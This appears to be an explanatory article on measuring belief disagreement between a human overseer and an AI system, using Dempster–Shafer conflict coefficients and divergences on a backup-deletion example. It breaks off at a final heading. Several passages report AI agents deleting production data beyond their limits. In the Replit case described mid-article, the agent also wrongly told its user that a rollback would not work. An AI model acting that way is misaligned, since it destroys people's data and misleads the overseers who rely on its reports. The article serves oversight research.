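# Measuring belief disagreement between a human overseer and an AI system

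## What it means for an overseer and an AI system to disagree about the facts

An overseer is the person who is responsible for checking an AI system and can overrule or stop it. The overseer and the system can hold different beliefs about the same facts, such as whether a scan shows a clot or whether a file still exists. The system's "beliefs" here are just the probabilities that it reports or that someone can work out from its outputs, whether or not the system has a mind. Researchers have proposed various ways to measure this difference in beliefs, many of them originally for merging sensor readings. An overseer could use such a measure as a warning, provided that it goes up when something is wrong.

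Suppose that an AI agent looks after a company's data and reports on last night's backup, which may be intact, incomplete or lost. The overseer gives probability 0.9 to intact and 0.1 to incomplete, while the AI system gives 0.9 to lost and 0.1 to incomplete. The disk that holds the originals is nearly full, and someone must decide whether to delete them. Deleting them does no harm if the backup is intact, but destroys the only copy if the backup is lost. A similar mistake has already happened at a Swedish television production. According to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, an agent with access to the production server erased a finished season in 2026, the backup system had failed, and the crew had to recut everything from raw footage.

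### Facts, goals and actions

The overseer and the AI system in the example may well both want to keep the data, but they disagree about the state of the backup. Tersman (2022) describes a factual dispute as one in which two people hold beliefs that cannot both be true. The philosopher Charles Stevenson contrasted disagreement in belief with disagreement in attitude, a clash over what the parties want or approve of. According to Oxford University Press's summary of his argument, scientific methods can normally settle disagreements in belief, while people who agree on every fact may still disagree in attitude. A test restore would settle whether the backup is intact, but it would not stop an agent that was set on clearing the disk whatever the backup's condition.

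Behaviour alone may not reveal which kind of disagreement is present. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup* describes an agent that mistook a user's home directory for a temporary backup and wiped it. Someone who saw only the deletion could have interpreted this mistake as disregard for the user's wishes.

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, put the distinction into a formula. They model a person's verdict on an AI system's behaviour as a sum over features of that behaviour. Each term multiplies how strongly the person believes the feature is present by how much the person values it:

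verdict = Σ (believed strength of feature) × (value of feature)

A person with sound values can therefore still reach a bad verdict because of a false belief. They illustrate this with an earlier experiment in which people watched video of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. The evaluators sometimes believed the hand was holding the ball when it was only in front of the ball, so they rewarded the wrong behaviour. The model compares a person's beliefs with the truth but doesn't include separate beliefs for the AI system, so it covers half of the backup case.

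Disagreement about the facts also differs from disagreement about what to do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018), a person can believe a claim, disbelieve it or suspend judgment, but can only do a thing or not do it. An overseer who is undecided about the backup and so leaves the originals alone has in effect decided to keep them. Two parties can also disagree about the facts but agree on what to do, or the reverse. If one gives 0.9 to lost and the other gives 0.9 to incomplete, both will keep the originals. If both give 0.95 to intact, they may still disagree about whether freeing the disk space is worth a 5% risk. *Disagreement* counts any difference in confidence as a disagreement, though it calls this use of the word slightly artificial. The wide sense is useful here because the proposed measures of disagreement are all calculated from degrees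 of confidence.

### Putting the beliefs into numbers

Much of the vocabulary for describing such disagreement comes from the theory of belief functions, or Dempster–Shafer theory. The statistician Arthur Dempster developed its core in the 1960s while working on statistical inference. His paper *Upper and Lower Probabilities Induced by a Multivalued Mapping* (1967) replaced the single probability of an event with a lower and an upper one, and gave a rule for combining sources of information. Glenn Shafer's book *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence* (1976) turned the method into a general account of belief based on evidence. Shafer's *Foreword* to a later collection credits J. A. Barnett with coining the name "Dempster–Shafer theory" in a 1981 article that brought belief functions into artificial intelligence.

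The first step is to list the possible states of the world, which together form the frame of discernment. The states must exclude one another, and the theory assumes that none is missing. In the example the frame is {intact, incomplete, lost}. Shafer (2016), in *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence turns 40*, stresses that the frame must be detailed enough to register the evidence. If the clues suggest an inside job, for instance, Sherlock Holmes needs a frame that separates insiders from outsiders. When backups are involved, a single entry for "lost" is too coarse, because it does not separate data that can be recovered from data that cannot. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* recounts how an AI agent deleted a company's database and the backups stored close to it. The user began to rebuild the records from payment data, calendars and email. The hosting provider, Railway,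 later said that it had restored the data, and that it keeps disaster backups as well as user backups.

A mass function then spreads a total weight of 1 over sets of states. Weight on a set means that the true state is one of its members, without favoring any of them. For example, a technician who has read only the backup log puts 0.5 on intact because the log records a success. The log also shows that the job wrote data, but not how much, so the technician puts 0.2 on {intact, incomplete}. The technician puts 0.1 on lost because of a disk warning, and the last 0.2 on the whole frame because such logs are sometimes out of date.

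The *belief* in a proposition is the total mass on sets that lie wholly inside it. The proposition's *plausibility* is the total mass on sets that overlap it at all, which equals 1 minus the belief in its negation.

| Proposition | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Incomplete | 0 | 0.4 |
| Lost | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Intact or incomplete | 0.7 | 0.9 |

The gap between the two columns is the weight that the evidence leaves undecided. When all the mass is on single states, belief equals plausibility and the mass function is an ordinary probability distribution. The overseer and the AI system state their beliefs this way in the backup example.

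The vacuous belief is the other extreme. It has all its mass on the whole frame and expresses complete ignorance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* uses two coins to explain how this differs from a 50/50 belief. Sophia knows that a Euro coin is fair, so she has belief 0.5 and plausibility 0.5 for heads. She knows almost nothing about an ancient coin except that it will not land on its edge. Her belief is 0 in heads, 0 in tails, and 1 in "heads or tails", so the interval for heads is from 0 to 1. A single probability for heads would have to be 0.5 for both coins.

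This affects what counts as a disagreement in oversight. An overseer who has never looked at the backup does not contradict an AI system that assigns 0.9 to the state "lost". If that overseer has to fill in a form with probabilities, they may write one third for each state, and the form will then show a disagreement that reflects no evidence on the human side. Researchers dispute whether belief functions are the best tool for recording ignorance. According to the encyclopedia entry, sets of probability distributions are more general, while Smith (2022) argues that belief functions do better at keeping degrees of belief in line with the evidence.

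Testimony can also leave some weight undecided. *Probability judgement* (Shafer, 2016) gives the example of a friend named Betty, who says that a limb has fallen on the listener's car. The listener considers her reliable with probability 0.9. If she is reliable, the limb fell, and if she is not, it may have fallen anyway. Her word therefore justifies a belief of 0.9 that it fell and a belief of 0 that it did not, with the remaining 0.1 uncommitted. If the overseer treats the agent's report "the backup is lost" in the same way, they put 0.9 on lost and 0.1 on the whole frame, so intact has a plausibility of 0.1. In the running example, the AI system instead puts its spare 0.1 on incomplete. This gives intact a plausibility of zero, which rules out the state that the overseer thinks most likely.

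Betty is more like an AI system than a temperature sensor is, but the comparison is still imperfect. The listener already has a figure for her reliability, and if she is unreliable, what she says carries no information. A model, however, may be reliable on one kind of question and unreliable on another, and its errors may be consistently biased in one direction.

### Calibration and conditional independence

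Most methods for interpreting a disagreement rely on two further ideas, the first of which is calibration. A party is calibrated if events to which it gives probability p happen a fraction p of the time. For example, if the AI system is calibrated, the backup is lost on nine in ten of the nights when the system gives a probability of 0.9 that it is lost. Calibration is a property of many cases taken together, so one wrong answer at 0.9 does not show that a party is miscalibrated.

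Two calibrated parties can still disagree sharply. Suppose 5% of nightly backups are lost. An overseer who knows only that figure can assign a 0.05 probability of loss every night and be perfectly calibrated. An AI system that reads the disk diagnostics might assign 0.9 on about one night in 22 and 0.01 on the others, and it would be calibrated too. On the nights when it assigns 0.9, the two parties disagree sharply because the AI system has more information.

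The overseer's and the AI system's reports are conditionally independent if, once the true state of the backup is fixed, knowing one report doesn't help predict the other. This fails when both rely on the same dashboard, since a stale dashboard misleads them both. Dempster's rule for combining two beliefs requires a similar independence between the uncertainties behind them, and Shafer gives an example where it is missing. Betty and Sally each say that they heard a burglar, but a dog in the house could have fooled them both, so the listener cannot combine their statements directly. The listener can instead add the dog to the frame as a separate question, then combine the evidence about the dog with the evidence about each witness. For the backup, this means asking whether the dashboard is current before counting the overseer and the AI system as two sources.

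### When a disagreement is dangerous

A divergence between two beliefs is dangerous if it would change a high-stakes action, or if it shows that one party is seriously wrong. The backup example meets the first condition because someone acting on the overseer's belief would delete the originals, which can't be undone, while someone acting on the AI system's belief would keep them.

Under this definition, the size of a disagreement is a poor guide to its danger. Suppose the company deletes originals only when the chance of a lost backup is below 1%. If the overseer puts that chance at 0.5% and the AI system puts it at 2%, their estimates are close, but the difference determines whether the originals are deleted. If one party is 90% confident that the backup is lost and the other is 90% confident that it is incomplete, they are far apart, but both would keep the originals tonight. Their disagreement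 may still be dangerous under the second condition, because an AI system that cannot tell a partial backup from a missing one may later be trusted with a task where that mistake would do more harm.

A number that warned of dangerous divergence would have to pass four tests:

1. It rises when someone is wrong about something that matters.
2. It stays low otherwise.
3. It shows who is likely to be wrong, or at least where to look.
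4. The overseer can compute it from beliefs that someone can actually obtain.

A measure that always gives its maximum value passes the first test but is useless, so the second test is needed. The second is hard to pass, as the calibrated pair with unequal evidence shows, because their probabilities diverge whenever the better-informed party learns something.

When an overseer and an AI system disagree, their two beliefs may not indicate which of them is wrong. In an example from Shafer, Betty and Sally contradict each other about whether the limb fell. Each had a prior probability of 0.9 of being reliable, independently of the other. Because they disagree, they cannot both be reliable. The remaining possibilities are that only Betty is reliable (0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09), only Sally is (also 0.09) or neither is (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01). Dividing by the total of 0.19 gives 9/19, 9/19 and 1/19. The listener's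 trust in each witness therefore drops equally, from 0.9 to about 0.47.

Deciding which party is more likely to be right requires outside information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists things that make one party better placed to judge, including evidence, background knowledge, time spent, distractions and bias. It also describes two students, Janice and Danny, who keep a record of the mathematics problems on which their answers differ. Each was right in 40% of them, and both were wrong in the other 20%. An overseer with a similar record of disagreements with an AI system would know how often to expect each outcome. The overseer and the AI system could also both be wrong about the backup, as they would be if it turned out to be incomplete. Even without a record, the overseer can use the content of the disagreement to decide what to check, which in this case means running a test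 restore.

The probabilities in the example are given, but in real cases they seldom are. Usually the overseer has only a hunch and the agent outputs only a sentence. Lang and Forré consider it unrealistic that people form probability distributions over whole sequences of events, and note that nobody has an explicit list of the features a human evaluator thinks in. If so, any frame of discernment we assign to the overseer is a guess.

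### Errors that both parties share

A shared error occurs when the overseer and the AI system agree and are both wrong. No measure of disagreement can detect one. If both assign a probability of 0.9 to the backup being lost, every formula that takes only their two beliefs as input gives the same value whether the backup is lost or intact.

How much this matters depends on how strongly the errors are linked. Suppose the only question is whether the backup is intact, and each party is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent given the true state, they disagree in 18% of cases and are both wrong in 1%. If every error comes from the same stale dashboard, they never disagree, even though they are both wrong more often, in 10% of cases.

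Something like this seems to have happened in July 2025 to Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur who was trying out Replit's AI coding agent. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives during a freeze meant to prevent any changes. It then told Lemkin that a rollback would not work. The Stack observed that Lemkin seemed to believe this, although Replit's own quick-start documentation described a rollback that also reversed database changes. Lemkin later recovered the data by hand and told Fortune that he would have challenged the agent if he had known what he had since learned. If he did believe the agent at first, comparing his belief with its statement would have shown full agreement until he tried the recovery himself.

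## What conflict coefficients and divergence measures register

Many formulas can measure the difference between the beliefs that an overseer and an AI system report. Some add up the weight that the two parties place on incompatible states. Others measure how far apart the two lists of numbers are. In the backup example, almost all of them are near their maximum, so it does little to distinguish them. In milder cases, their values differ widely. Some rise even when the parties agree completely or when one party has no information.

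Researchers have often tried these formulas on invented numbers. The formulas need only two sets of beliefs, so they can be applied to a person and a model as easily as to two sensors. However, their assumptions, especially that the sources are independent, are less likely to hold for a person and a model.

### The conflict coefficient

Dempster's rule multiplies every mass from one source by every mass from the other. Each product goes to the states that the two sets share. If they share none, the product has nowhere to go, and the conflict coefficient K is the total of these stranded products:

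K = Σ m₁(B) × m₂(C), over all pairs of sets B and C with no state in common

The backup example has four products:

| | AI system: incomplete (0.1) | AI system: lost (0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer: intact (0.9) | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| Overseer: incomplete (0.1) | 0.01 | 0.09 |

The parties name the same state only in the bottom left cell, so K = 0.09 + 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.99. Dempster's rule discards this 0.99 and rescales the remaining 0.01 to 1, so the combined result is that the backup is certainly incomplete. Researchers have long disputed whether this conclusion is sensible.

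If both parties state ordinary probabilities, K is also the chance that an outcome drawn from the overseer's probabilities differs from one drawn independently from the AI system's.

Shafer's own measure was a transformation of K, as Daniel and Kratochvíl (2021), in *Hidden Conflicts of Belief Functions*, point out. This "weight of conflict" is

log(1 / (1 − K))

With natural logarithms, the weight is about 4.6 for the backup example. It runs from 0 to infinity and spreads out the top of the scale, so that K = 0.999 gives 6.9. It is also additive when a third source joins, because the shares that survive each combination multiply and their logarithms therefore add. But the weight ranks pairs of beliefs in the same order as K, so it cannot detect anything that K misses.

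K can be above zero even when the two parties agree. If both give 0.5 to intact and 0.5 to lost, K is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, because two independent draws from the same even split differ half the time. If both give 0.9 to lost and 0.1 to intact, K is still 0.18. For two identical probability distributions, K is zero only if both parties are certain. Martin (2019), in *Conflict management in information fusion with belief functions*, concludes from such cases that K does not measure conflict between sources.

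Destercke and Burger (2012) point out in *Revisiting the Notion of Conflicting Belief Functions* that the value of 0.5 for the same even split depends on assuming independence. Dependence between the two draws could make them always match, which gives a conflict of 0, or never match, which gives a conflict of 1. Someone who doesn't know how the sources depend on each other can say only that the conflict is between 0 and 1. This uncertainty arises when an overseer and an AI system read the same dashboard, and a single figure for K doesn't show it.

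The conflict coefficient K treats ignorance more sensibly. A vacuous belief puts all its mass on the whole frame, which overlaps every set, so K is 0 whatever the other party believes. This holds only if the ignorant party can report a vacuous belief. If the overseer must instead assign one third to each of three states, K rises to 0.67, whatever probabilities the AI system reports.

### Distances and divergences

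The most widely used distance between mass functions is that of the information-fusion researcher Anne-Laure Jousselme and colleagues. It compares the two masses on each set and also takes into account how much different sets overlap:

d = √( ½ Σ Σ [m₁(A) − m₂(A)] × [m₁(B) − m₂(B)] × |A∩B| / |A∪B| )

The last factor is the number of states that A and B share, divided by the number of states in at least one of them. In the backup example, all the mass is on single states, which overlap only with themselves. The two parties' masses differ by 0.9 on both intact and lost, so d = √(½ × (0.81 + 0.81)) = 0.9.

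Cheng, Deng and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Distance Measure for Random Permutation Set* that a full distance must be symmetric, never negative, and zero only for identical beliefs. It must also obey the triangle inequality, which means that the distance between two beliefs is never greater than the sum of their distances to a third. Jousselme's distance has these properties, so two identical 50/50 beliefs are at distance 0. The drawback is that it also counts ignorance as distance. An overseer with a vacuous belief is at distance 0.76 from the AI system in the backup example, although the two do not contradict each other.

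Jiang (2016), in *A correlation coefficient of belief functions*, found that Jousselme's distance also understates conflict more as both sources spread their beliefs over more states. If one source splits its belief evenly between two states and the other splits its belief evenly between two different states, they contradict each other completely and K is 1, but Jousselme's distance is only 0.71. With three states each, the distance falls to 0.58.

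Tessem's distance avoids this by first turning each mass function into betting probabilities, which share the mass on a set equally among its states. (Philippe Smets, who developed a version of the theory called the transferable belief model, proposed this conversion for making decisions.) The distance is then the largest gap between the two parties' probabilities for any set of states:

T = max over A of |BetP₁(A) − BetP₂(A)|

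T is easy to interpret because it is the largest difference between the two parties' betting probabilities on any yes-or-no question about the backup. It is 0.9 in the backup example and always 1 for completely opposed parties. But T doesn't distinguish a vacuous belief from a considered judgment of one third for each possibility, because both lead to the same betting probabilities. In either case, T between the overseer and the AI system is 0.57.

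Information theory offers divergences instead. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the average penalty, in bits, for relying on distribution Q when P is correct:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(s) × log₂( P(s) / Q(s) )

The divergence is infinite in both directions in the backup example, because each party gives probability zero to the state that the other thinks most likely. If the AI system moves a probability of one in a thousand from incomplete to intact, the divergence from the overseer to the AI system becomes 8.8 bits, while the divergence in the other direction stays infinite. If it moves only one in a million, the 8.8 bits become 17.8. Few people could say which of these probabilities is closer to their own doubt, but the choice roughly doubles the result.

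The Jensen–Shannon divergence removes the infinities by comparing each party with the average M of the two:

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

For the backup, M assigns 0.45 to intact, 0.1 to incomplete and 0.45 to lost. Each party assigns 0.9 to a state to which M assigns 0.45, and both match M on incomplete, so each party's belief diverges from M by 0.9 × log₂ 2 = 0.9 bits. The divergence between the parties is therefore 0.9 bits out of a possible 1. This measure is symmetric and is zero for identical beliefs.

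The belief Jensen–Shannon divergence applies the same formula to mass functions, with sets in place of single states. Xiao (2018), in *Multi-sensor data fusion based on a generalised belief divergence measure*, extends it to any number of sources with different weights. When all the mass is on single states, it equals the ordinary version, so it is again 0.9 bits for the backup. Xiao replaces masses of zero with 10⁻¹² to keep the logarithms finite. This is harmless here, but it would turn the infinite Kullback–Leibler divergence into about 36 bits, which is an artifact of the replacement.

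This divergence compares masses set by set and ignores overlap between different sets. A party who is certain that the backup is "intact or incomplete" is therefore 1 bit away from a party who is certain that it is intact, and also 1 bit away from a party who is certain that it is lost. This is awkward for oversight because a vacuous overseer diverges from the AI system by the full 1 bit, more than the 0.9 bits between two parties who flatly contradict each other. *A new belief divergence measure for Dempster–Shafer theory* describes a later attempt to fix this by using belief and plausibility to account for how sets are related.

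### Measures that combine two numbers

K goes wrong when the parties agree but are uncertain, and distances go wrong when one party is ignorant. Several researchers have therefore used a quantity of each kind. Weiru Liu's two-part measure simply reports K and Tessem's distance side by side:

conflict = ⟨K, T⟩

Two beliefs conflict only if both numbers exceed a threshold ε. The backup example gives ⟨0.99, 0.9⟩, which counts as a conflict at any threshold below 0.9. Two identical even splits give ⟨0.5, 0⟩, and an overseer with a vacuous belief compared with the AI system gives ⟨0, 0.57⟩. Neither pair counts as a conflict because each includes a zero. Someone still has to choose ε, and Jiang also objects that most later steps, such as giving sources different weights, need a single value rather than a pair.

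The degree of conflict in subjective logic is a single value. Subjective logic is a relative of belief function theory in which an opinion includes an explicit amount of uncertainty u, the mass on the whole frame. Jøsang, Ivanovska and Muller (2015), in *Trust Revision for Conflicting Sources*, define

degree of conflict = ½ Σ |P₁(s) − P₂(s)| × (1 − u₁)(1 − u₂)

Here P₁ and P₂ are the parties' projected probabilities for the states, which use a base rate to divide up any uncertainty. The backup example gives 0.9, since neither party's opinion contains any uncertainty. If either party's opinion is vacuous, the second factor is zero, so the conflict is zero.

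Jøsang and colleagues apply the formula after a third person has discounted both opinions. Discounting moves part of an opinion's mass to the whole frame because its source may be unreliable. In their example, the third person is Alice, who hears from Bob that the locals love a restaurant and from Clark that it is bad and that no locals go there. In the backup example, the third person might be a manager who hears from both the overseer and the AI system. If the manager trusts each of them halfway, the degree of conflict falls from 0.9 to 0.11. A low figure may therefore mean that the manager had little faith in either party.

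They then use the conflict to lower trust in the sources, with a larger reduction for the more uncertain one. With uncertainties of 0.4 and 0.1, the more uncertain source receives four-fifths of the total reduction. This could backfire in oversight, because when a cautious overseer disagrees with an AI system that is confidently wrong, trust in the overseer would fall more than trust in the system.

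The table compares five pairs of beliefs. The technician is the one from the previous section who has read only the backup log. In the last pair, the two parties are on either side of the company's 1% limit for deleting the originals. The values for the last two measures assume equal base rates and no discounting.

| Beliefs compared | K | Jousselme | Belief Jensen–Shannon (bits) | Tessem | Degree of conflict |
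|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer and AI system | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Technician and AI system | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| Two identical 50/50 beliefs | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Vacuous overseer and AI system | 0 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0 |
| 0.5% and 2% chance of loss | 0.025 | 0.015 | 0.004 | 0.015 | 0.015 |

In the last row, the disagreement determines whether the originals survive, but every measure is close to zero. K is even lower than the 0.039 it would be if both parties put the chance of loss at 2%.

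### Conflict as an alarm

Smets thought the conflicting mass should stay visible as an alarm, so he kept it on the empty set, the set containing no states, whereas Dempster's rule removes it and rescales the rest. Lefèvre, Elouedi and Mercier (2011), in *Towards an alarm for opposition conflict in a conjunctive combination*, sort the problems such an alarm can reveal into two kinds. The sources may be unfit to combine because one is unreliable, they are not distinct, or they describe different objects. Or the model may fit reality badly, for instance because the frame lacks the true state.

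These possibilities also apply to the backup. The overseer may have looked at Monday's backup and the AI system at Tuesday's. Or the backup may be complete but encrypted with a key that nobody has, which is not covered by "intact, incomplete or lost". In either case, the alarm does not mean that the AI system is wrong about what it examined. Pichon, Jousselme and Ben Abdallah (2019), in *Several shades of conflict*, similarly note that inconsistent information about a ship may reveal that it is faking its position signal.

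A measure used as an alarm must also stay low when the sources agree, and K does this badly. Lefèvre and colleagues constructed an example with two sources that nearly agree. One assigns 0.60 to the first of two states, 0.30 to the second and 0.10 to the whole frame, while the other assigns 0.59, 0.31 and 0.10. K is 0.363. When they swapped the second source's two main masses so that it favored the other state, K rose only to 0.447.

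Their remedy, the *combination with adapted conflict*, mixes two ways of combining the sources. One keeps the conflicting mass on the empty set, and Dempster's rule removes it. The distance d between the sources sets the mixture:

combined mass = d × (result with conflict kept) + (1 − d) × (result of Dempster's rule)

Dempster's rule assigns no mass to the empty set, so the adapted conflict is d × K. For the sources that nearly agree, it is 0.01 × 0.363, or about 0.004. For the opposed sources, it is 0.29 × 0.447, or about 0.13. That is more than thirty times higher, while K is less than a quarter higher. In the backup example, the adapted conflict is 0.89. It is zero when the two beliefs are identical or when one of them is vacuous.

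The rule also deals with a problem that gets worse as sources are added. Once a product has landed on the empty set, no later source can move it, since the empty set has nothing in common with any other set. K therefore never falls as sources are added, and it can rise even when the sources are identical. With copies of the first source above, K is 0.36 for two copies, 0.82 for five and 0.97 for ten. Lefèvre and colleagues combined up to 25 sources, first all in agreement and then with one dissenter. Beyond about 20 sources, K no longer showed whether the dissenter was there.

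With many sources, the adapted rule uses the largest distance between any two of them. This distance stays small while all the sources agree, so the rule indicates little conflict even as K approaches 1. A single dissenting source is enough to raise it. Tessem's distance separated these two cases better than Jousselme's did. The problem of high K despite agreement hardly arises with one overseer and one model, but it would if the overseer sampled the model's answer twenty times and combined the answers as separate sources. Those samples would also not be independent.

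When K is exactly 1, Lefèvre and colleagues set the adapted conflict to 1 as well, which makes the rule discontinuous. For Jiang's opposed even splits, Jousselme's distance is 0.71, so the adapted conflict would drop from 1 to about 0.71 if the parties shared even a little belief.

### What a measure of conflict should do

Destercke and Burger approached the question from the other end, by first setting out the properties that a measure of conflict should have. They began with sources that each name a single set of states. Two such sources conflict completely if the sets are disjoint and not at all if they overlap. From this they derived requirements for mass functions:

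1. Conflict is highest when no set that one source supports overlaps any set that the other supports, and it is zero only when the sources do not conflict.
2. It is the same in both directions.
3. It does not rise when a source becomes less precise.
4. A vacuous belief adds no conflict ("ignorance is bliss").
5. It does not rely on an assumption about how the sources depend on each other unless evidence supports that assumption.

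Pichon and colleagues also list Destercke and Burger's requirement that splitting a state into more specific ones should not change the measured conflict. For example, the company might divide "lost" into "recoverable" and "unrecoverable".

K meets these requirements when the sources are independent, but Jousselme's distance does not. If two parties are both certain that the backup is intact and one of them weakens its belief to "intact or incomplete", the distance rises from 0 to 0.71, which violates the third requirement. Splitting "lost" into "recoverable" and "unrecoverable" reduces the distance between a vacuous belief and certainty of loss from 0.82 to 0.71. K stays at 0 in both cases, but only because the parties can assign mass to the pair "recoverable or unrecoverable". If two parties who are both certain of loss must divide their probability evenly between the two new states, K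 rises from 0 to 0.5.

More basically, conflict cannot be a distance because it violates the triangle inequality. If one party is certain that the backup is intact, another is certain that it is lost, and a third knows nothing, the third conflicts with neither of the others. Its conflicts with them therefore sum to zero, while the conflict between the first two is total. Daniel and Kratochvíl make the same general point, and Martin adds that a third expert should be able to reduce a conflict.

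Researchers disagree about whether identical beliefs must have zero conflict. Destercke and Burger do not require it, but Martin makes it an axiom. Another of his axioms is that conflict is zero exactly when one belief is "included" in the other. He multiplies Jousselme's distance by 1 minus a degree of inclusion, which is the share of one party's sets that lie inside sets of the other. In the backup example, both parties have some mass on "incomplete", which is one of two sets for each of them. On the more lenient of his two ways of counting, the degree of inclusion is 0.5 and the conflict is only 0.45, even though this shared set carries just a tenth of each party's belief, because the degree of inclusion is not weighted by mass. *A Comparison of Conflicts between Belief Functions* criticizes the inclusion axiom as too strong and possibly ad hoc.

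### Internal and hidden conflict

Milan Daniel proposed in 2010 that K combines conflict within each party's belief and conflict between the parties. A belief has internal conflict when its mass supports mutually exclusive states. One measure of this is 1 minus the plausibility of the most plausible state. By this measure, the overseer in the backup example has an internal conflict of 0.1, a party with an even split has 0.5, and a party with a vacuous belief has none. For the two identical even splits, all of K comes from conflict within the parties' beliefs.

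"Conflict" is a slightly misleading word, since internal conflict in a probability distribution is uncertainty, which a calibrated party should have about a coin toss. If the overseer and the AI system both lower their confidence in the same state from 0.9 to 0.6, and both assign the remaining probability to the same other state, K rises from 0.18 to 0.48 even though their distributions are still identical. An alarm based on K would therefore go off more readily for two cautious parties than for two overconfident ones.

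K can also be zero when the parties disagree. In an example from Daniel and Kratochvíl, applied here to the backup case, the overseer puts 0.6 on {intact, incomplete} and 0.4 on {intact, lost}, while the AI system puts everything on {incomplete, lost}. The overseer finds "intact" fully plausible, and the AI system rules it out. K is still 0 because each of the overseer's sets overlaps the AI system's set. Liu's measure doesn't flag the disagreement, since one of its two numbers is zero, and the adapted conflict is also zero. Tessem's distance registers the disagreement at 0.5, because the overseer's betting probability for "intact" is 0.5 and the AI system's is 0.

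Daniel and Kratochvíl call this a hidden conflict. It shows up when a second, independent source reports the same masses as the overseer, which raises the mass on the empty set from 0 to 0.48. With a real overseer and a real model, the second report would seldom be independent of the overseer's. Pichon and colleagues had earlier defined a family of conflict measures that combine the joint belief with itself a chosen number of times. Using the joint belief once gives K, and using it twice gives 0.48 for the hidden conflict. However, using it twice also raises the score of two identical 50/50 beliefs from 0.5 to 0.875, so the stricter measure makes false alarms worse.

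### New measures

Pellegrini and Brunelli (2026), in *Uncertainty Measures in Evidence Theory*, counted 65 measures of the uncertainty in a mass function, 43 of them from the last decade. Many of the newer measures are small variations on older ones, and their inventors defended them with numerical examples chosen for the purpose. The formal properties of a large number of measures remain unchecked. The most influential, Deng entropy, fails some reasonable requirements, and several measures derived from it have the same problem.

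That survey covers the uncertainty of one belief, including its internal conflict, and not the difference between two beliefs. But researchers who compare pairs of beliefs have some of the same habits. Jiang compares conflict measures mainly by whether their values look reasonable in small invented cases, although he also proves that his own coefficient has several desirable properties. That coefficient is 0.99 for the backup example and 0.63 for the vacuous overseer and the AI system, so it still counts ignorance as conflict. Cheng and colleagues describe an extension of Jousselme's distance to ordered sets. The extension lost some of the properties of a distance because of how its inventors changed the formula.

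Formal proofs do not establish which measure an overseer should use. In *Robust Dempster-Shafer Evidence Fusion with Chaos-Conflict Measurement and Historical-Experience Weighting*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove five properties of their new measure, including symmetry and insensitivity to refinement. The measure deliberately combines conflict between sources with vagueness within each source. On a frame of three states, their similarity score is 1 for two parties who are certain of the same state but only 0.12 for two parties who both know nothing. Combining the two may help when merging classifiers, the task they tested it on, but an overseer who saw the low score could not tell whether the parties disagreed or were both uninformed.

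None of the measures below depends on which beliefs are true or on the consequences of an action. All except the Kullback–Leibler divergence also give the same value if the overseer and the AI system swap beliefs, so they cannot show which party is wrong.

| Measure | Backup example | What it registers | What it misses or confuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | 0.99 | Weight on incompatible states | Counts shared uncertainty as conflict; can be 0 when the parties favor different states; climbs as sources are added |
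| Shafer's weight of conflict | 4.6 | The same as K, with more detail near the top | The same as K |
| Jousselme's distance | 0.9 | Differences in mass, allowing for overlap between sets | Counts ignorance as disagreement; shrinks when opposed parties spread their beliefs |
| Tessem's distance | 0.9 | The largest gap in betting probabilities | Cannot tell ignorance from an even split |
| Liu's two-part measure | ⟨0.99, 0.9⟩ | Cases where both K and the betting gap are large | Hidden conflict; needs a threshold |
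| Adapted conflict | 0.89 | Incompatible weight between sources that are far apart | Hidden conflict |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence | Infinite | States that one party thinks likely and the other nearly rules out | Depends heavily on tiny probabilities; differs by direction |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.9 bits | Differences between two probability distributions | Cannot represent ignorance |
| Belief Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.9 bits | Differences in mass, set by set | Ignores overlap between sets; can rate ignorance above contradiction |
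| Degree of conflict (subjective logic) | 0.9 | Differences between parties who both claim to know | Falls when a third person distrusts either party; depends on base rates |

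## Zadeh's example and the dispute over combination rules

Someone who has both beliefs about the backup may want to merge them before deciding what to do with the originals. Dempster's rule is the best-known way to do this, but on these numbers it returns the one state that both parties thought unlikely. Lotfi Zadeh, the computer scientist behind fuzzy set theory, criticized the rule in 1979 using an example with the same structure. Researchers still disagree about whether the problem is the rule or the beliefs people put into it.

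### Dempster's rule applied to the backup

For any non-empty set of states A, Dempster's rule gives

m(A) = Σ m₁(B) × m₂(C) / (1 − K), over all pairs of sets B and C whose overlap is exactly A

where K is the conflict coefficient. For the backup, three of the four products make up K = 0.99. Only the 0.01 for incomplete with incomplete is left, and dividing it by 1 − K gives 1.

The combined belief is that the backup is certainly incomplete, with zero chance that it is lost. A company that deletes originals whenever the chance of a lost backup is below 1% would therefore delete them, even though the AI system put that chance at 0.9.

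Dezert and Smarandache show in *DSmT* that the rule assigns 1 to the shared state, "incomplete", if both parties give it any positive mass, such as one in a million or 0.5. If either party gives it zero, K is 1 and the rule returns 0/0. They point out in *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* that, for ordinary probabilities, this happens whenever each state has at least one source that rules it out.

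A later report can cause the same breakdown. Suppose a quick test restore suggests masses of 0.95 for intact and 0.05 for lost. The combined belief already has all its mass on incomplete, so it conflicts totally with the new report. The rule is then undefined, and the most informative piece of evidence has no effect.

### What Zadeh concluded

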